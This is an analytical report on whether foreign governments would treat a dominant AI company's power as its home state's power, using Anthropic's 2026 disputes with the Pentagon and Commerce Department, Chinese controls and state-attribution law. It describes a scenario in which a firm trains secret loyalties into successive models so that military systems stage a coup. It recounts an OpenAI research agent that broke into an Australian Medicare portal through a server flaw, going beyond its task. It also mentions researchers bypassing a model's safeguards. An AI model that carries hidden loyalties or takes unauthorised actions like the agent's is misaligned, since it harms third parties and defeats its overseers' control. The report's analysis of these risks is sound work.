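# Whether foreign states would treat a dominant AI firm's power as its host nation's power

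## The question and the ideas it needs

Private companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, with far more money than governments spend on AI. Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of American private investment in 2024, according to Adam Segal's essay *The AI Balance of Power* for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. If one of these companies became as powerful as a state, other governments would have to decide whether that power belonged to the company or to its home country. A government that saw the company as an arm of its home country would have reason to race or attack that country. A government that saw the company as a separate actor, and a danger to the home country too, might help that country rein it in.

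In this report, a dominant firm is a company so far ahead in AI that no rival company, and perhaps no single government, can match what its systems do. Its host state is the country where it has its headquarters and whose law can bind it. For most of the leading companies, that is the United States. As of October 2026 no company is dominant in this sense, and perhaps none ever will be. The worry is that a firm could become dominant quickly, and that its host state would then be unable to enforce its laws against the firm.

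### How a lead of months could turn into dominance

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. They will need it to patch software before other systems find the holes, to catch fraud too fast and subtle for human auditors, and to run the drones that stop other drones. In her account, every army eventually depends on AI to defend against other armies' AI.

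Several suppliers share that role today. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and a customer can swap one company's model for another's without much loss. Cotra claims that a lead of a few months would matter more once AI systems match people at AI research and each system speeds up work on the next. The gap in capability would then widen even if the gap in time stayed the same, because the leader would make more progress in each month.

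*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose twenty-two authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, calculates how much AI progress could speed up if AI did the research. The result depends on r, the returns to research effort. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but better AI adds to the supply of automated researchers. If r is below 1, the first effect is stronger and progress fades. At exactly 1 progress keeps its pace, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as r stays there. Estimates that the paper takes from Ho and Whitfill put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If AI did all the research, r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year of progress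 at today's rate would take about five weeks. Once a leader had held that pace for three months, a rival three months behind it would trail by two and a half years of progress at today's rate.

"Nothing else got in the way" is a large assumption. Chan and colleagues list several obstacles, including a shortage of computing power for experiments, tasks that AI cannot yet do, and slow steps such as training runs of three months or more. The limited data suggest that no explosion is possible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, and nobody knows whether they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that neither gains in efficiency nor gains in capability can keep the loop going alone. Efficiency gains get more research out of the same chips, but they are limited by the tasks AI still cannot do. When AI becomes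 capable of more kinds of research, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more work. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also thinks runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, because the time for one trip round the loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

These are real objections to an explosion without limit, but Cotra's argument requires less than that. Ord describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. A feedback loop that runs fast for a year and then stalls could still put one company ahead of all the others, at least until they catch up.

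At home, Cotra expects the police and the armed forces to rely wholly on that company, since nothing else would be good enough to defend against the company's own systems. If the company had trained those systems to put its values or its chief executive ahead of the ordinary chain of command, the effect would be as though foreign double agents ran the whole US government. Alternatively, the company could sell nothing and use its best system to develop weapons that threaten the US military. She proposes requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking both.

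Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats private firms as much less of a threat. Of the organisations that might build such a system first, it rates a company the least likely to end up ruling, because the company's government starts with far more hard power, can monitor it, and can seize it or threaten to. The government therefore prevails, provided that it looks in time. The two accounts differ on that condition. Companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them, and Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either miss this internal use or fail to specify what companies should report. By Anthropic's own count, which it chose to publish, AI did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1%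 in March.

### Two readings and a mixed case

A foreign government cannot know how the contest between a dominant AI firm and its host state will end, but it must act on some view of the outcome. The *extension reading* is the belief that the firm's power is, in effect, the host state's power. The *separate-actor reading* is the belief that the firm pursues its own ends and may threaten the host state too.

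*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which spy drones from an authoritarian country approach a robotics company in a market economy, apparently to steal trade secrets. The company shoots them down, then attacks drone facilities in the foreign country without any authority to do so. Its own government is outraged and sends in law enforcement. The scenario then follows the conflict at home, but in the first hours the attacked country would have to decide who had attacked it. If it sees the company as an extension of its host state, it will conclude that a foreign power has bombed it and that the host government's outrage is staged. If it sees the company as a separate actor, it will conclude that the host government is arresting the culprits, and the sensible response is to hold fire and perhaps share its intelligence on the company.

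Neither reading fits if firm and state have merged, or if the firm has captured the state. A merger could come late and fast. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) analyses war games in which players found complete nationalisation harder in the United States than in China. When the American side tried it, it usually did so near the end of the game, often through some public-private partnership. Forethought likewise expects, in its note on world government, that the host would step into a leading private project in haste. So a foreign government might correctly treat the firm as a separate actor, and a merger could make that reading wrong within months.

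Under capture, the firm controls the state rather than the reverse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a chief executive who has replaced staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. That generation passes it on, until military systems also have it and stage a coup. Such a loyalty would be very hard to detect. This is arguably the worst case for foreign governments. The host would still have ministers and embassies, but its ministers' promises would not bind whoever holds power, and there may be no one left inside to help. Foreign governments that relied on the extension reading would correctly treat firm and state as one power, but would be wrong about which of them gives the orders.

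Existing relations between states and AI firms already show some of this complexity. Singh and Reuel, in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, object to treating state and company as simple adversaries and sort their dealings into four modes, in which the power of each can grow or erode. Early in 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum to hand over its models without guardrails, and CFR's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* asks whether a state is truly sovereign if a private firm can limit its use of a decisive military technology. Segal recounts that the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk while US forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. A foreign analyst could cite that episode as evidence that the firm's power belongs to its host state or that it is separate.

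### Balancing, the security dilemma and preventive action

Three ideas from the study of international relations describe what governments do about a stronger power. Balancing means building up one's own strength, or joining others, in order to offset that power: Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are among the governments that, as Lawfare reports, back AI models of their own. (Dependence worries them as much as danger does, so the example is an imperfect one.)

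In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and their response leaves everyone worse off. For example, a country might build a computing cluster to find security flaws in its own networks. Its neighbour, knowing that the cluster can also find flaws in other countries' networks, might then build a bigger one.

Preventive action is the use of force or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, such as a cyberattack that wrecks a training run before the system could threaten anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that superpowers will disable threatening AI projects rather than accept a large disadvantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes such measures in order of escalation, from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data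 centres or chip supply chains.

Specialists differ widely on how likely this is. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and other analysts near the bottom. They also point out that a decisive advantage from AI may be technically impossible, because it would have to blunt an enemy's ability to retaliate. But a government can still start a war over an advantage that it wrongly expects its rival to gain.

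All three ideas bear on whether multipolarity, a world with several centres of power and none able to dominate the rest, would keep a dominant firm in check. In a world of five capable states, one of which hosts the firm, the other four might see the firm as an actor separate from its host. If so, the firm must contend with their power as well as its host's. They can deny it chips and customers, and refuse to take it in if it tries to move abroad. The host can slow the firm down with less fear that a rival will use the pause to overtake it.

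If the four instead hold the extension reading and nothing else changes, the same chips and AI programmes are directed against the host. Its ministers see rivals arming, conclude that they would lose if they restrained their best company, and either leave it alone or pay it to go faster. American companies already make that case for themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows how thoroughly they adopted the language of national security in their submissions on the federal AI Action Plan, and argues that equating AI leadership with national security makes meaningful regulation very hard to defend. A race that foreign governments enter to contain the firm can therefore leave it with fewer limits and closer ties to its state, which makes the extension reading more accurate than it was at the start.

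The world is hardly multipolar in AI. Segal calls it bipolar, since in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China had 15%. If AI begins to improve itself, he thinks the middle powers may never catch up. Most governments could not balance a dominant firm by building a rival to it. They would have to rely on leverage they already have, such as control over parts of the chip supply chain or the threat of force, and these would affect the host state at least as surely as the firm.

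### What a government believes and what it does

A government's threats against Washington are weak evidence that it thinks an American company works for Washington. Suppose Chinese officials conclude that the American government no longer controls an American firm. They can ban the firm's products, but that may hurt it little if it earns its money elsewhere. The American state has exports they can tax and allies it worries about. It can also sign an agreement and send police into the firm's offices. Believing the firm is independent may therefore lead the officials to press Washington hard, as the one party they can bargain with or punish.

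Foreign states may also doubt that a firm's independence will last. Patell and Guest note that the US government could buy strategically decisive capabilities from companies that remain independent of it, and that the Pentagon has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. A foreign general who accepts that a firm is private can still plan for the US military acquiring its systems. Most of the firm's data centres also stand on some state's territory, so a strike on them would usually be an attack on that state, whatever he believes about the company.

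The reverse also happens. A small country may be sure that the firm's power is its host nation's power and still cooperate with both, because it can't join an AI race or launch a strike and wants access to the models.

What a foreign government demands is probably better evidence of whether it sees the company's power as Washington's than how hard it pushes. A government that demands Washington shut a system down is assuming that Washington and the company could want different things, while one that demands Washington promise never to use the system is treating them as one. This is only a clue, because diplomats can make either demand for show.

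An analyst judging how a particular foreign government will treat a particular firm should therefore start with the visible ties between the firm and its host, above all whether the host can direct the firm or only stop it. The next step is to establish when the law counts a company's act as its state's act, and so what a victim may lawfully do in reply. The analyst needs both to say whether the foreign government is likely to misread the situation, and in which direction. Precedents show how governments treated earlier companies with state-like power, and the record of 2025 and 2026, including Iranian strikes on data centres and China's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model, shows how they have treated AI firms so far. The analyst can then estimate, with rough numbers if necessary, whether the government will race, strike or help, and ask what could still change its mind.

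## Judging how closely a firm is tied to its home state

A host state may have the power to stop a firm without having the power to direct it. The *power to stop* is the ability to block what a firm does, for example by banning a sale or keeping a product from foreign customers. The *power to direct* is the ability to make the firm do what the state wants, such as designing a weapon that its managers would rather not design.

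A host state that can only stop the firm from acting can still cut another country off from an AI system that the country's banks rely on. To turn the firm's best systems against that country, the state must be able to direct the firm, unless the firm already agrees with the state.

Foreign observers can also see a state's bans much more easily than its orders to build something. Customers notice a blocked product within hours, while the state gives instructions about what to build in classified contracts and private meetings. Foreign analysts therefore see many companies obey bans, and may overestimate how readily those companies would obey other orders. A ban only requires a company to switch something off, whereas building a system to order takes months of work by researchers who can resign, stall, or do the job badly in ways that officials would struggle to detect.

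The inference is partly right, though. A government that can close a company at will can offer to leave it open in return for favours, so a government with enough power to stop a company may also have some power to direct it. How much is hard to judge, and Anthropic's dealings with the US government in 2026 are probably the best evidence so far.

### What a foreign government can see

Ownership is the easiest tie to check. A state that controls a firm's shares can usually appoint its managers, which is strong evidence that it can direct the firm. Private ownership is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a government can pressure a company it doesn't own. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, as the Romanian newspaper Adevărul reported in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its two-year Pentagon award, capped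 at $200 million, is worth at most about a quarter of one percent of that sum. The US government could not influence such a company much merely by withholding its own money, although it could frighten off other customers.

A military contract is good evidence that the armed forces want a firm's systems and may already hold copies of them. It is poor evidence of who decides what the firm builds next, since the firm may have insisted on limits in the text. (When a contractor's acts count as the state's own in law is a separate question.)

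An analyst can learn from a statute what officials could attempt. The best-known example is China's intelligence law, which foreign governments cited against Huawei. A case in which officials used such a law on a company that objected is much stronger evidence, but such cases are rare.

Shared staff and secrets are the hardest ties to see, and they may be the earliest sign that a firm and a state are merging. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so the company could support classified projects. A foreign intelligence service may learn of such a clearance without learning how the company's staff use it, and will probably assume the most threatening use.

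The best evidence that a firm and its home state act independently is an open dispute that harms both. A ministry and a company could stage a quarrel, but they are unlikely to stage one that loses the company major customers and puts officials' emails before a judge. Even then, the two can fight over one clause while cooperating on everything else.

### Anthropic's refusal and the orders of 27 February

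The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputes. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, versions made for national security work. By January 2026 the terms for Pentagon users allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

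These limits were written terms that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means, and it could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. Claude Gov contained a monitoring tool, but it recorded only risk scores, which the company could not read. The Pentagon could use its copies against any target, subject only to whatever refusals Anthropic had trained into them. A foreign general should perhaps care more about Anthropic's lack of control than about the quarrel that followed.

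In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers did not have AI surveillance in mind when they wrote existing law. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

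The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that CFR describes as reserved for America's adversaries and never before used on an American company. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later called these threats inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

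Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred all defence contractors from any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military, and formalised the designation on 3 March. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and it continued contract negotiations, in which it described the two sides as "very close".

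The government's reason for doing this is still disputed. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, as Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. On that account, the dispute was over who decides how the military uses AI. Fried argues in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a paper for the Hudson Institute, that if every supplier writes its own rules, one operation could satisfy one company's policy and break another's, and commanders would discover this in the middle of a crisis. Thayer (2026), writing for a Trump-aligned think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a military that depends on the company's product can't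 let it keep control over lawful uses. Anthropic maintained that the government was punishing it for speaking out.

### What the courts decided

Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California blocked the orders in March. Her injunction, Lin (2026), did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch suppliers. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had not given it a proper chance to respond before acting. She also found that Hegseth had misused the statute he relied on, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models. The government's lawyers later backed away from that claim.

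Anthropic had to challenge a second designation, made under a different statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington. The court declined to suspend the designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Because the statute covers risks from "any person", the majority concluded that it didn't require hostile intent. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the judges accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't alter the model after delivery.

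Some of the evidence for this is contested. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents the majority relied on. In one, Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency. In the other, Anthropic objected that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms of use. Judge Lin had examined refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, seemingly the same incident as the first, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had said in February that the company "never raised objections to particular military operations".

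Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, since it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Until then, the Pentagon can tell its contractors to remove Anthropic's products, while Judge Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban.

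No court has had to decide whether the Pentagon could have compelled Anthropic to lift its limits, because Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the law that comes closest to a power to direct the firm, but chose to exclude the company instead. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. American judges may well give the state more room in wartime, when foreign governments would worry most.

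### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend software against attack. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered the company by letter to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either version, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times (2026).

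The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The company objected as it complied, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and open process set out in law, and that this order did not follow one.

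Most of what the public knows about the trigger comes from Anthropic. The company says Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards to identify software flaws and, in one case, obtain code showing how to exploit one. It also reported that older, weaker models it tested could do the same. The government disclosed much less. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked the Commerce Department who in the administration could restore access, and by what criteria.

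The legal basis was shaky too. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. He also treated a reply from the model as an export of the model. A user who types a question never receives the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, and under past rulings potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In the directive's favour, rivals can use large numbers of replies to train a copy, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has complained about. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the directive on 23 June.

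Anthropic complied and negotiated. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, Fortune (2026) reported. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models, Lutnick wrote. Axios noted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that he did not explain the phrase. Anthropic gave a more specific list. It trained a new filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found, though the filter also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. It pledged early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas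 relevant to national security, its own technical staff to work beside government testers, and a significant share of computing power for the testers' research. It also promised to show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them.

### What the quarrel and the shutdown prove

An analyst who favours the separate-actor reading can cite Anthropic's refusal to comply with the Pentagon in February. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, which sued, told a court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, and won one of its two cases. The Pentagon would hardly have needed to blacklist Anthropic if it could have directed the company.

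An analyst who favours the extension reading can point to the events of June. A cabinet secretary sent a single letter, with no stated reason and no interagency review, and the company obeyed although it thought the order was a mistake. By the next morning, foreigners everywhere had lost access to two of the best AI models. A French government advisory council called this the kill switch made real.

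Publicity about Anthropic's principles tends to hide a further argument for the extension reading. The company refused two uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, but its terms left the Pentagon free to use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. The Chinese or Iranian government could accept that Anthropic makes its own decisions and still find little comfort in what it decided.

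Both analysts are partly right, because the power to stop a firm is different from the power to direct it. The events of 2026 are strong evidence that Washington can stop Anthropic. In February, officials tried to use that power to direct the company, threatening to exclude it unless it changed its terms, and failed. In June they tried something similar with a far more damaging threat and got real concessions, which let the government see new models and gave it some influence over their release. None of Anthropic's published commitments covered surveillance or autonomous weapons. The power to stop Anthropic therefore gave the government some power to direct it, but on matters where the company already accepted that the government had a legitimate role.

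The arrangement could change quickly. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls it a "fragile truce". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress acts, American developers can lose their flagship products with little notice.

Washington's success in June is also a poor guide to how it would fare with a dominant firm. Hegseth could threaten to drop Claude because he had other vendors to choose from. If no other system were good enough, dropping the supplier would hurt the Pentagon more than the company. The June order worked because Anthropic feared the penalties and chose to obey, and a company that no longer feared its government might not obey. Foreign officials who concluded from 2026 that Washington can control its AI companies could be badly wrong about a later,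 more powerful firm.

### The other American labs

The Pentagon gave matching awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised the same concerns. If he was right, the Pentagon had at least two very different kinds of relationship with these firms, and a foreign ministry would miss the difference if it only counted contracts.

OpenAI's conduct in June is harder to interpret than Anthropic's. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. The administration had asked for a staggered release, and nobody reported a licence order like the one Anthropic received. OpenAI may have agreed that the model needed more testing, or it may have feared the same treatment as Anthropic, whose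 products had become unavailable two weeks earlier. Outsiders can't tell which, so a quiet relationship is much weaker evidence of how closely a firm is tied to its home state than an open fight.

Accounts of the formal rules also conflict. Fried writes that an executive order of 2 June requires companies to give the government access to their newest models before release. Dan Wang and Julian Gewirtz, two China specialists writing in CNA's *Can America avoid a 'Jack Ma moment'?*, describe the review it created as voluntary. If Fried is right, Anthropic's pledges after the shutdown would matter less, because it was promising what it was already required to do.

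On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that its terms are internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and gives the president no say over what the companies build or for whom. But to Beijing, the president and the heads of rival firms signing one document probably suggests closer ties between the government and the firms than the text supports.

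### China's controls on its own firms

Many American analysts already see Chinese companies as extensions of the state. Fried quotes a study from the Center for a New American Security, according to which the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". The controls that Wang and Gewirtz list are severe, but most of them are examples of the power to stop a company from acting.

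Beijing has blocked Chinese companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips, even after the Trump administration cleared those chips for sale. It has reportedly restricted foreign travel by some AI researchers. When Meta bought the AI agent company Manus, Chinese officials reviewing the deal reportedly told two of Manus's founders not to leave the country. The authorities soon ordered the parties to unwind the deal.

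The chip ban is the most interesting of these because it is, in effect, an instruction to buy Chinese chips. Beijing wants its AI companies to support the domestic chip industry, and a company that can't buy from Nvidia has few alternatives to Chinese suppliers. The state also tests how models handle politically sensitive subjects, which gives officials a direct say in what the models will answer.

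The Manus case is not a clear example of a state directing its firm, because the founders sold to an American giant and Beijing had to step in to undo the sale. Manus, like Anthropic, had aims of its own, but a Chinese company can't hold out against its government for as long. After Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, criticised regulators in 2020, the authorities cancelled the stock-market listing of his Ant Group, which still hasn't gone public. Wang and Gewirtz write in CNA that nobody in China doubts the state would win such a struggle, though Chinese AI labs complain bitterly about government overreach. Their article is a commentary, and it describes the travel limits only as reported. If it is broadly right, foreign states could more safely treat a dominant firm's power as its host nation's when the firm is Chinese than when it is American, because a Chinese firm would find it harder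 to keep refusing its government.

The table applies the indicators to Anthropic and Manus. The last column shows how much weight an outside analyst should give each indicator as evidence that the state can direct the firm.

| Indicator | Anthropic (United States) | Manus (China) | Weight as evidence of power to direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and finance | Private investors; $81.3 billion raised on Nasdaq in November 2026 | Founders sold to Meta; Beijing ordered the parties to undo the sale | High if the state holds control, otherwise low |
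| Military contracts | Up to $200 million from July 2025; the Pentagon cancelled its contracts in 2026 | Unclear | Low for future models; the military can still use copies it holds |
| Laws that compel | Officials threatened the Defense Production Act but did not use it; export controls for 18 days | Review of the foreign purchase; state tests of AI models | High only where a firm gave way on something it had refused |
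| Staff and secrets | Top Secret clearance; staff and computing power promised for government testing | Officials reportedly told two founders to stay in China | Moderate, and hard to observe |
| Open disputes | Refused the Pentagon, sued, won one case and lost another | No long public fight; Chinese labs complain in conversation | High, as evidence against |
| Power to stop | Strong: the company obeyed by the next morning | Strong: the state reversed a completed purchase | Low alone, higher when the state trades it for concessions |
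| Power to direct | Failed on weapons and surveillance; partial on testing and release | Plausible but largely unproven | The quantity to estimate |

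## When international law makes a company's act the state's act

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was using for its own research broke into an Australian government website. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by browsing websites or running code.) Australia had to decide whether it had a complaint against the company, the United States, or both. The rules of attribution, which determine when conduct counts as an act of a state, make it harder to hold a state responsible than most people would expect. The US government can buy from a company, intimidate it and win concessions from it without becoming legally responsible for what the company does.

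### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to study public spending on medicines. After repeated refusals, the model tried other routes to the data and opened both public and non-public files on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurer Medicare. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the incident in New York on 24 September (*Press conference*, 2026).

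Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives more detail, drawn from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister later gave parliament. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency when it tried the portal, whose public reporting page had a serious flaw that let anyone run commands on the server without an account or password. The model used the flaw to list files, read parts of the internal program files and settings, and write a small test file to the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had opened patient records or deleted data.

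The breach took place early on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in the United States). OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing the activity of models in training, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). It notified Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's staff first looked at the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September, before Australia received any formal notice.

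### The default rule and its exceptions

The standard statement of the law is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001. States have never turned them into a treaty, but international courts treat the main rules on attribution as customary law, which binds every state. A state is responsible for conduct that counts as its own and breaks one of its international obligations.

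By default, the acts of private people and companies do not count as acts of their state, even if the state licenses them, taxes them and could have stopped them. Australia can therefore hold the United States responsible for OpenAI's acts only under one of the exceptions. The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility do not cover the responsibility of bodies other than states, so Australia has to rely on its own law to hold OpenAI itself responsible.

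Article 4 covers the organs of a state, such as its ministries, courts and armed forces. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States under American law. International judges sometimes treat a private body as an organ anyway, but only if it depends so completely on the state that it is merely the state's instrument, and OpenAI is far less dependent than that.

The answer changes if a state organ runs the model itself. Had an American intelligence agency used the same system on its own computers, the break-in would have been an American act. Showing that the model went beyond its task probably wouldn't have been an excuse, because under Article 7 a state answers for organs that exceed their authority. Likewise, whatever American forces did with the Pentagon's copies of Claude was the conduct of the United States, regardless of who trained the model or what Anthropic thought.

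Article 5 applies to a company that the law empowers to do part of the government's work, such as a private firm that guards prisoners, and only while it is doing that work. Selling software to the Pentagon does not give a company public authority, and OpenAI's researchers did not need such authority to ask about spending on medicines. But if Congress licensed AI companies to break into foreign networks that attack Americans, and one of them broke into the wrong network under that licence, the United States would probably be responsible.

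Article 8 of the United Nations text covers people who act on a state's instructions "or under the direction or control of" that state. Whether a state gave instructions is the simpler question. OpenAI's own research team set the task, and nobody has produced evidence that an American official had any part in it.

Now suppose that the US health department had hired OpenAI to compare what countries pay for medicines, and that the agent had broken into the portal to finish the job. The department would have given instructions for the research but not the break-in. The Commission writes in its commentary on Article 8 that a state does not, in general, take on the risk that a private party will carry out its lawful instructions unlawfully. Lawyers would argue over whether the break-in was incidental to the task or clearly beyond it. That argument could become common, since people who use AI agents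 usually set the goal and leave the method to the agent.

Under Article 11, a state is also responsible for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The best-known example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, found no proof that the militants had acted for Iran when they stormed the building. But Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities then approved the occupation and decided to prolong it, so the Court treated the occupation as Iran's act from then on.

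Washington never claimed the Medicare breach as its own, and silence or even praise would not be enough to make it the state's act. But a president might well be tempted to claim a more impressive operation. If a dominant firm disabled a rival's missile sites without asking anyone, and the president announced the next day that America had done it, the announcement would make the attack an act of the United States.

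### How much control is enough

Control is the harder half of Article 8, and courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have. In the 1980s the United States paid, trained and armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped choose their targets. Nicaragua sued, and in 1986 the ICJ ruled that even a decisive American role in financing and organising the Contras did not make their abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had *effective control* of the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

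The United States still lost most of the case because of its own acts, including arming the rebels. The Court also held it responsible for attacks on Nicaraguan ports by Latin American operatives, because American personnel had paid them and given them direct instructions.

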